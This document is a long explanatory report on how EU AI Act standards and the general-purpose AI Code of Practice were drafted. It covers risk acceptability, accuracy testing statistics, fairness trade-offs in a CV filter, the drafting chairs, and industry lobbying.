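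The draft text in the iTeh Standards catalogue requires a provider to identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. For each essential requirement, from risk management to cybersecurity, the provider must then select one or more of four approaches: a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, or some other technical solution. The draft's example of the last approach is a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that develops its own solution based on an in-depth assessment of the risks of that use.

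An auditor can check much of this, including whether the strategy covers every requirement and whether the company ran the tests it had planned. ANEC, the consumer organisation, welcomed the standard on the CEN-CENELEC website for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That description is accurate, but because the standard covers processes, a company could follow every procedure correctly and still sell a filter that rejects too many suitable women. Conformity with EN 18286 therefore supports a presumption that the company meets Article 17, but the filter itself still has to meet Articles 9 to 15.

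### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and they measure the effect against the organisation's own objectives. The Commission called the differences "foundational" when it ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17.

Suppose a company sells a CV filter that often rejects qualified people with foreign names. If the company looks only at risks to its own objectives, it will weigh lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers against revenue. Those risks may be small, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not any of them complains. The Joint Research Centre had found the same focus on the organisation in much of the existing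 work by ISO and IEC.

The two standards also give the provider different choices. A company that uses ISO/IEC 42001 selects from a list of controls (safeguards such as reviews or access rules). According to adamleonsmith, a harmonised standard may not allow this open selection. Under prEN 18286, the provider may choose how to meet a legal requirement but not whether to meet it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, helps to set up an AI management system, and the Joint Research Centre thought that a European standard could reuse some clauses from it. An annex to prEN 18286 shows which parts of the two documents correspond, so a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 could build on its existing work.

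### Article 9: who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but it does not specify who decides this. The provider makes the first judgment, and for most of the uses in Annex III no outside body reviews it before the system goes on sale.

CEN-CENELEC's Enquiry draft of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider first adopts a policy for setting the criteria, then sets them. It identifies hazards in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, estimates the risk from each, and compares the result with its criteria. It must reduce any risk that is too high. Article 9 puts designing the risk out first, as far as technically feasible,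 followed by controlling what is left and then informing and training users. The provider then tests the measures, evaluates the remaining risks individually and together, and keeps reviewing them after the sale.

The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Such data can show how often a filter makes mistakes, but not what error rate is acceptable. A checker can establish that the provider wrote down a limit, gave reasons for it and stayed within it, but the draft contains no figure for judging whether that limit is too generous. An annex gives guidance on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

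The sentence about acceptable risk levels comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also supplies some of the draft's definitions. This approach suits medicine better. The patient who bears a device's risk usually also gets the benefit, so the manufacturer can weigh one against the other for the same person. Outside bodies also check most devices above the lowest risk class. With a CV filter, the employer gets the benefit, the applicant bears the risk, and the provider usually checks its own work.

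Fundamental rights also make risk harder to estimate. The Enquiry draft of EN 18286 borrowed its risk terms from an earlier text of prEN 18228. Under those terms, harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights. Its severity depends on the nature and strength of the interference, how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it affects children or others at particular risk. The draft adds that severity need not be a number. A provider may therefore have to combine a measured probability with a description of severity in words, and there is no formula for that.

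The same draft listed ways to verify that measures against such risks work. A provider can consult the people affected or organisations that represent them, test the system in real conditions, ask independent experts to review it, or consult the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. These methods are sensible and might uncover harms that laboratory tests would miss. But they are not reproducible in the checklist's sense, because two panels of experts can disagree about the same filter. The definition of verification in the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 no longer includes this list.

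### Article 15: how accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions for use. No draft standard on either property appears to have reached Enquiry yet, so the Commission's request is the best guide to what the standards will contain.

In its request, the European Commission defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task the provider designed it for. This is broader than statistical accuracy, which is one of several possible measures. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable accuracy metrics and levels, taking the risks into account. The Commission also asks for metrics and defined levels for specific kinds of system, but only "where justified".

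The Joint Research Centre likewise thought standards might not be able to set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted general rules requiring providers to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate. It also wanted standards to specify the conditions under which providers must test robustness, meaning resilience to errors and unexpected conditions. The drafts will therefore most likely set procedures, with thresholds for a few types of system at most.

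Cybersecurity, the other part of Article 15, already has a public draft that comes closer to a test. The draft, prEN 18282, covers attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue. For each type of attack, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution achieves its goal, and it has a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. A tester can plant poisoned data and see whether the provider's measures catch it. But where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another that it can justify in its documentation, so assessing cybersecurity also requires some judgment.

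A standard that only sets procedures can still be demanding. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. Suppose a provider wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its system makes errors in fewer than 1% of cases. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To bring this below 5%, the provider needs to test at least 299 cases without an error. If it allows for one error, it needs at least 473.

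These 299 cases support a claim about the whole population, not about each group within it. A group that makes up a tenth of the population would contribute about 30 cases, and 30 error-free results rule out only error rates above roughly 9.5%. To make the 1% claim for each group, the provider needs 299 cases from each, or 2,990 for ten groups. For a small group, such as deaf applicants for a specialised job, that many cases may not exist.

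The test would also fail many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but it would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Its provider might be tempted to repeat the test with new cases until the system passed. Repeated attempts could also help a bad system pass. With an error rate of exactly 1%, a system has about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. A good standard would therefore limit the number of attempts or adjust the calculation for them, and would require the provider to report every attempt.

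Technical experts are well placed to write such rules, but they cannot use statistics to decide whether the limit should be 1% or 5%, or whether 95% confidence is enough. The calculation also works only if someone knows the right answer in each case. For a fall detector, a video recording can show whether the person fell, but an employer who uses a CV filter never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

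### Article 10: which kind of equality?

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. In July 2026, JTC 21 was still developing separate standards on bias and on datasets.

The Joint Research Centre wanted the standards on data to specify methods for measuring how representative, correct and complete a dataset is. It also wanted them to tie the provider's measures to the risks the provider has identified, and to require evidence that the provider's chosen metrics are suitable. It did not recommend a particular measure of fairness, and a simple calculation shows why choosing one is difficult.

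Imagine a hiring tool that selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones in each of two groups. The groups differ only in the share of applicants who are suitable for the job, which is half in Group A and a fifth in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 5 | 8 |
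| Selected in total | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 89% | 67% |

This tool is fair by one common measure, because suitable applicants are equally likely to be selected whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unsuitable applicants. Yet it selects people from Group A almost twice as often. A third of the people it selects from Group B cannot do the job, compared with a ninth of those from Group A, so the employer may start to distrust its recommendations for Group B.

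The provider can correct either result, but only by making something else worse. If it selected two unsuitable applicants from Group B instead of eight, 16 of the 18 people selected from that group would be suitable, or 89%, as in Group A. But an unsuitable applicant would then have a 10% chance of selection in Group A and a 2.5% chance in Group B, and the tool would select fewer people from Group B. If the provider instead selected 45 people from each group, at least 25 of those from Group B would be unsuitable, because the group has only 20 suitable members.

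Better engineering would reduce these conflicts but not remove them all. Let *p* be the share of people in a group who are suitable, *t* the share of suitable people that the tool selects, and *f* the share of unsuitable people that it selects. The share of selected people who are suitable is then *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share must also differ, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable person. Even a perfect tool would select 50 people from Group A and 20 from Group B.

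Which measure matters most depends on whose interests count. A suitable applicant cares about the 80% chance of selection, while the employer cares about how many of the selected people can do the job. An equality body might look first at the gap between 45 and 24. If a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, EU discrimination law requires the employer to show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts judge this case by case rather than against a fixed number.

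The figures for suitability may be unfair. If the provider took them from past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated people in Group B, the true share of suitable people in that group could be well above 20%. A tool with equal error rates would then reproduce the managers' prejudice.

This tool would pass if the bias standard required equal error rates but fail if it required equal selection rates. JTC 21 could avoid choosing a measure by making providers calculate and report all of them, but someone would still have to decide whether the results are good enough.

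### How far should standards go on fundamental rights?

Some critics think standards bodies should not make decisions of this kind at all. EU product law was meant to keep political decisions with the EU institutions and leave only technical ones to the standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to these bodies and is therefore unlikely to ensure that fundamental rights are protected. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, trace the difficulty to the Act's product-safety model. The Act uses harmonised standards and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, to guard against harm to fundamental rights as well as safety.

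The hiring example supports the critics' case against fixed limits. A court weighs a right against other interests in a particular situation, but people setting a pass mark have to decide before the situation arises. Setting a numerical limit would also suggest that discrimination below it is officially acceptable.

The case against having any standard on rights is weaker, because the Act obliges providers to manage risks to fundamental rights whether or not a standard exists. Without one, each provider must work out how to do so alone. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ho-Dac (2023) criticised the proposed Act and the draft request for linking standards to fundamental rights without explaining how the two relate. But she concluded that the standards should take rights into account, because many of the risks they are supposed to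 reduce are risks to rights.

The 2025 request is somewhat more concrete. CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, and report how they ensured that the standards conform to EU law in these areas. The Commission still did not give them a method for translating a fundamental right into a clause of a standard.

A middle position is that standards should regulate procedure and disclosure and leave value choices to others. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt call their version "ethical disclosure by default" in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They share the worry about the bodies' legitimacy, and add that if the bodies merely follow whatever consensus they find, the companies that develop or use AI will have to settle the unresolved questions. They propose that standards instead set minimum requirements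 for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide can do so locally. The provider of the hiring tool would publish all the figures in the table, and an employer and its works council could discuss whether they were acceptable for that job.

JTC 21's risk management draft follows the procedural half of this proposal but shows much less sign of the public half. A provider's risk management records are mainly for the provider and its supervisory authorities. Article 13 entitles the employer to accuracy figures and, "when appropriate", to figures for specific groups, but it gives applicants no right to either. Disclosure to the employer alone is a weak safeguard, because an employer that saves money with the tool has little reason to reject it. Publishing the figures would at least allow unions, equality bodies and researchers to object.

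Standards for individual sectors could go further and set thresholds. The Commission's request allows them and mentions the biometric uses in Annex III. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that accuracy standards for language processing and computer vision were under development. Software that searches camera footage for a missing person's face is a good candidate for a threshold, because flagging the wrong person is clearly an error and testers can collect thousands of cases. A threshold would be especially useful there because providers of such systems need harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment.

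Clear limits would give companies certainty. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". With a set threshold, a provider knows when it has done enough, but if it must justify its own limit, it has to guess whether an authority will agree.

But sector standards need experts in every sector, and JTC 21 already has too few people to finish the general ones. Narrowing a standard's scope also doesn't turn a value choice into a technical one. Recruitment experts could define "suitable" better than a general committee, but they would have no better mandate to decide how large a gap between men and women the law should tolerate.

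Technical experts should therefore decide how providers measure errors, how many cases they need, how often they may repeat a test and what they must report. Sector standards can add limits for errors that everyone defines in the same way, such as a false match in a face search. Limits on unequal treatment should come from the legislators, or from the Commission through common specifications, because both answer to voters at least indirectly. Until one of them sets these limits, the company that sells a CV filter will choose both the measure of fairness and the limit, and an authority or a court can usually correct those choices only after the filter is on the market.

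## How was the general-purpose AI code drafted, and what did its chairs decide?

Thirteen unpaid outside experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants could comment on their drafts, but nobody voted on the text, and the experts did not need the participants' consent. The Commission chose the experts, cleared every draft before publication and kept some important questions for itself.

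### A deadline with hardly any procedure

Article 56 required the first code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code existed by August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, the Commission could adopt its own common rules. Under the article, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, and civil society, industry, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not specify who writes the text or how to settle disagreements.

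The legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised this gap in April 2025, noting that Regulation 1025/2012 governs the drafting of standards, whereas the code rested on Article 56 alone. It complained of "no structured rules, no transparency, and no democratic safeguards". The criticism of the law is fair, because the AI Office had to devise the procedure itself. But "no transparency" is an exaggeration, since the Office had already published three complete drafts.

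The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set most of the rules on who could take part in the drafting. The Office issued it on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and gave applicants until 25 August. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group of people. The Office encouraged organisations that spoke only for themselves to work through a representative body. Academics and independent experts needed relevant expertise but could be based anywhere.

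Taking part required time but little money. The AI Office held the meetings online, and participants, unlike most experts in JTC 21, did not have to join a national body first.

The AI Office also ran a public consultation, which gave the chairs the material for their first draft. It drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. Participants could join as many of the plenary's four working groups as they liked.

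### Who the chairs were

The table gives each person's field and main affiliation at the time of appointment.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (human-centred AI, ELLIS Alicante); Alexander Peukert (copyright law, Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (societal impact of AI models, Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (digital and AI law, University of Ottawa) |
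| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald (AI in science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (standards for advanced AI, Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (systems design, independent) |
| 3. Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio (deep learning, Université de Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (AI policy, KIRA Center, Berlin); Nitarshan Rajkumar (AI research and policy, Cambridge) |
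| 4. Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (AI regulation, Centre for the Governance of AI); Anka Reuel (technical AI governance, Stanford) |

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and Schaake was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019. Ten of the thirteen came from EU countries, but eight worked mainly at institutions outside the EU. Peukert and Castets-Renard were the only law professors, and both worked on copyright. The three groups on systemic risk had experts in AI safety and policy but relied more on the Commission for legal advice.

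The AI Office selected the chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered. It looked for subject expertise, independence, and the ability to handle a large process with many competing interests. The European Commission said it had also sought geographical diversity and gender balance. Shortly before the announcement, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, members of the European Parliament from three different parties, asked the Commission how it was choosing the chairs. Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* that the Commission had not replied by the day the chairs started work.

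Chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the code. The European AI Office wrote only that it "might" publish these declarations. It set no specific rule on former employers. The Commission disclosed in Zacherl's biography that he had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The Commission rejected a similar rule for JTC 21 because it would have shut out AI providers. In the code process, however, company employees could comment on the drafts and explain technical problems to the chairs, though they could not be chairs themselves. JTC 21 could separate drafting from advice in the same way, but it already has too few drafters and would need many more independent people willing to draft.

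The AI Office paid neither the chairs nor the participants. It told the chairs to expect weekly commitments and intensive working periods until April 2025, but the work lasted until July. Such a post is easier to take for academics whose employers let them spend time on public service than for people paid by the hour. The AI Office planned to hire a contractor for logistics, including "consolidating inputs". That task could affect the code's content, because chairs with little time may rely on a summary of the comments instead of reading them all.

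### One round, step by step

The round that followed the first draft shows how the process worked:

1. **Preparation.** On 23 October 2024 the chairs held a first workshop for providers, with guiding questions prepared in advance.
2. **Draft.** The Commission published the first draft on 14 November.
3. **Working group meetings.** In the week of 18 November the chairs took questions from participants and put their own questions to them in online polls.
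4. **Written comments.** Participants had until noon on 28 November to comment on the Commission's Futurium platform. The chairs received 354 submissions.
5. **Provider workshops.** The chairs met providers separately. The AI Office took minutes for all plenary participants.
6. **Meetings with politicians and officials.** The chairs presented their work to national experts on 27 November, to the AI Board on 10 December and to a working group of the European Parliament a day later.
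7. **Revision.** The Commission published the second draft on 19 December.

With so many participants, few could speak at a meeting, so written comments were the main way for most of them to influence the text. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, reported that at the first meeting on transparency and copyright, preselected speakers from rightsholders and technology companies briefly presented their positions. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

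The chairs had three weeks between the comment deadline and publication to deal with the 354 submissions, and the Commission also had to check the new draft in that time. The chairs acknowledged in their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the short interval had limited them mainly to clarifications and essential details. The draft grew from 36 to 66 pages. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs left making the parts fit together for later versions.

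| Version | Published | Working group meetings | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Week of 18 November | 28 November |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 13 to 17 January 2025 | 15 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | 30 March |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | |

The second round was badly timed because participants had to write their comments over Christmas. The groups on governance and copyright met on 16 and 17 January, after the written deadline, so participants could not hear the chairs explain those parts before commenting. The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but needed about three weeks longer.

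The third round was better because, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the working groups, the provider workshops and a plenary that summed up the discussions all took place before written comments closed. In the opening statement of *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote that they wanted to share their work and thinking "as early as possible".

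Outsiders could compare each draft with the one before but could not trace a change to the comment that prompted it. In the survey on the second draft, the AI Office promised to keep answers confidential. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain and users' rights in copyright, voluntarily published its own answers.

The last stage was the least open. The public saw no further draft in the more than three months between the final comment deadline and the finished code. The Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows that some governments saw more. Peukert discussed the "final version" with the German government on 25 June and with the Italian and Finnish governments on 27 June, about two weeks before publication.

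### What the chairs could settle

Officially, the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what participants submitted. The European AI Office wanted the final code to reflect the submissions as far as possible, but also to implement the law convincingly. When these aims conflicted, the chairs had to choose. Participants were supposed to look for common ground, but the chairs could, and sometimes did, include measures that most participants opposed. A convenor in JTC 21 cannot do this, because a draft there needs consensus before it can move on.

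Earlier drafts of the copyright chapter would have required providers to check datasets compiled by other organisations before training on them. At the last plenary, the chair told participants that the drafters might drop this duty because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. The final code omits it, as COMMUNIA reported. Measures to stop models from producing copies of protected works were more contentious, and the chairs changed them significantly from one draft to the next.

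The chairs also reorganised the code, replacing the first draft's goals, measures and sub-measures with objectives, commitments and measures in the second. In the final text, the four working groups' material became three chapters. The first group split its work into chapters on transparency and copyright, and the other three combined theirs into one on safety and security. That chapter's front page names all nine people who chaired or co-led the three groups (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

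The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate all the groups and keep the text consistent, but never did. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the finished chapters as "separately authored". Two lawyers wrote the copyright chapter in dense legal language. The safety chapter is much longer, and its third draft included drawings and summaries of changes. This division later made it easier for a company to sign one chapter without signing the others.

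### What the Commission kept for itself

The AI Office wrote the template for the summary of training content, one of the most sensitive documents, without the chairs, although Article 56 lists that summary among the subjects a code should cover. Every provider must use the template to publish its summary, even if it declines to sign the code. The Office showed participants its preliminary ideas for the template and accepted comments until 31 January 2025.

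The Commission also explained in its own guidelines which models and companies the duties cover. In the second draft, the AI Office inserted a note that the Act already defines systemic risk, and suggested that some of the chairs' ideas on the subject might fit better in the Office's guidelines. Even the code's list of systemic risks was supposed to start from an AI Office proposal.

Peukert's account shows that the Commission closely followed the rest of the text. According to the Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, before publication the drafters coordinated every draft with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback. The university attributes the two-month delay mainly to this coordination and writes that the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated".

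The account comes from one co-chair's university and mostly concerns copyright, where a specialised Commission department was also involved. The Commission may have intervened less in other chapters. But Peukert had little reason to play down his role, and the Commission's power to judge the finished code gave all the chairs a reason to take its views seriously.

The nine chairs of the safety groups described their part differently, as that of independent experts whom the Commission had appointed "to lead the drafting", in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission similarly announced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that it had "received" a text by 13 independent experts. Both descriptions are accurate about who wrote the code, but the word "received" doesn't show how much the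 Commission had already read and commented on.

A fuller account may have to wait until 10 July 2030, because the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before then unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) called for a report on the successes and shortcomings of the code's design, so that regulators elsewhere could learn from it. The AI Office could publish such a report itself or release the chairs from their promise. The report would be most useful if it covered the months after March 2025, which have the least public documentation.

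### Approval and signatures

The Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after publication and one day before the duties began. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Board's separate assessment was also positive. The Commission could move faster than it later did with EN 18286 because it had cleared every draft of the code, and because an adequacy assessment carries less legal weight than a citation.

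Providers decided individually whether to sign the code. The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An older version of the Commission's list has 28 names, and the latest has 21. Eight organisations, including Lawise and Cyber Institute, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. None of the large AI companies has left, and the Commission gives no reason for the departures.

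| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the code's safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Article 56(7) of the Act expressly allows providers whose models carry no systemic risk to limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which include transparency and copyright. The Act does not mention companies that accept only the safety chapter, but the Commission allowed xAI to do so. It would be odd to reject a voluntary commitment on the gravest risks because the company refused one on copyright.

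Meta argued that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path (Kroet, August 2025). Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba are still missing from the Commission's list of signatories, although Peukert presented the third draft to Alibaba in May 2025. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta's refusal and xAI's partial refusal show that companies could say no, but they were under some pressure to sign because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

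### How the procedure differs from JTC 21's

| | The code | JTC 21's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Just over nine months from the opening plenary to the final text | 21 months from project approval to adoption for EN 18286; most others unfinished |
| Authors | 13 named experts, whom the AI Office appointed | Experts whom national bodies and observer organisations appoint; no public list |
| Conflicts of interest | Chairs may have none that affect their impartiality | Company employees may draft |
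| Public drafts | Three before the final text | Normally one, at Enquiry |
| Disagreements | The chairs decide | The committee seeks consensus |
| Vote | None | National bodies vote at Enquiry and usually again at the end |

The code was drafted faster than the standards mainly because a small group could settle arguments itself, without then having to win a vote. The chairs' task was also easier in some ways, because they wrote for a small number of providers and their text did not have to meet the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. A committee that adopted their method would save time, but it would probably not write standards in all ten requested areas in nine months.

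The code was drafted openly partly because the AI Office gives the text away and so, unlike the standards bodies, has no sales to lose by publishing drafts. But the code also shows that experts of Bengio's standing will draft a contested text under their own names.

People who disagree with a draft have more ways to oppose it in JTC 21 than they had with the code, because they can take an objection beyond the working group to the national bodies that vote. A participant in the code's plenary could raise a point again at a working group meeting, in written comments or in a private meeting with the chairs, which the AI Office encouraged, according to Goethe University. But the same chairs considered the point each time, and after March 2025 there was no new public draft to comment on. The chairs answered to the AI Office, which had appointed them, and participants could not remove them or appeal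 against their choices.

The right to vote does not help everyone equally, though. Consumer groups and unions have no vote in JTC 21, but they could send comments directly to the people writing the code, as companies did. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Even without a vote, the code would have been fairer if the chairs had explained publicly why they rejected the main objections to each draft, although this would have taken some of their scarce time.

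### The code for marking AI-generated content

The AI Office again appointed independent chairs for the code that supports the Act's rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The chairs wrote the first draft after a public consultation and revised it using participants' comments. There were two working groups instead of four, one for each part of the code. Cooley's *EU AI Act* explains that providers must mark AI-generated content, while the organisations that use these systems must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The groups held their first workshops in November 2025, and the chairs published their first draft on 17 December. The AI Office had allowed about ten months for the work, slightly more than it had originally planned for the first code. It also invited organisations to sign only the section that applied to them, so a partial signature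 like xAI's became a normal option. The Commission and the AI Board found this code adequate too. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, just before the marking duties began, and the Commission counted 266 by 18 November. They include Meta, which had refused to sign the earlier code but evidently did not object to codes of practice as such.

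## Did AI companies have more say over the code than others?

AI companies had better access to the chairs than anyone else, and they influenced parts of the text. The chairs wrote that they had softened some duties because providers objected. There is only circumstantial evidence that companies influenced the most criticised change, which removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The companies did not get everything they wanted.

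### Access to the chairs

Providers could reach the chairs through the separate workshops as well as the meetings open to everyone. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) justified the workshops by noting that providers are the code's main addressees. Article 56 does give providers a more prominent role than civil society.

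Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the process in the spring of 2025. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published that April, 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitees. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The French company Mistral AI was also on the list. About 350 other organisations could not attend the workshops.

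At the large meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though insiders said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could apply to speak, but the deadline could fall before they had seen the document under discussion. Some did speak, including COMMUNIA, which criticised the copyright measures. The chairs also received 336 written submissions on the second draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

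The AI Office had promised every participant minutes of the provider workshops, but the two groups' sources said that it never distributed them. This is a more serious complaint than the existence of separate workshops, because the other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard. The European Writers' Council also asked for a full list of participants and did not receive one. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

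Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. The chairs planned one only for the last round, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told her group at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of workshops for providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement more fairly, saying it could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, although the Act did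 not require it, and gave providers direct access.

Google saw the imbalance the other way round, complaining in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers, but the chairs did not take votes, so numbers mattered less than the chance to explain a problem directly to the chairs.

### What the April 2025 report can show

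Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl relied on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft said what they wanted. Their account of who had access is credible because the Commission had announced the workshops publicly, and people who attended the other meetings described them under their own names.

The evidence of influence is weaker. The groups saw what the companies asked for but not how the chairs decided, and the Google and Microsoft papers were addressed to member states. The report also came out more than two months before the final code, so it could not cover the last changes.

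At least one of its comparisons is wrong. It states that the third draft replaced a ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" with reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output. The third draft kept the ban, except for open-source models, alongside the requirement to make reasonable efforts. The chairs had weakened a different duty, which was to make "best efforts" to stop a model from reproducing protected works.

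The report also identified the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers. The think tank's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

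Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that a consultant distorted a summary, but the AI Office should still have published the consultants' declarations of interest.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, later wrote that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text in the months after March 2025, when the public saw no new draft. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit that campaigned for a stricter code. Such meetings were a normal part of the process. Exclusive access to the text would be much more serious, but their article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence for it.

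### Pressure from companies and the US government

The companies mainly complained that the code went further than the law. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft also argued that its requirements went beyond the AI Act. In February 2025, five months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign. Google cast doubt on its own participation. About a week after Meta and Google made their criticisms, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

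In a letter to the Commission, the US Mission to the EU called the code too burdensome and urged a pause in applying the Act. The press reported the letter in late April, more than a month after the third draft appeared. The letter therefore probably did not prompt that draft's concessions, though earlier American criticism and tariff threats may have contributed to them.

Virkkunen made her promise between the second and third drafts, and the Commission cleared each draft before publication. Companies could therefore have influenced the text through the Commission as well as the workshops. The published documents don't show whether this happened.

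### Three provisions from draft to draft

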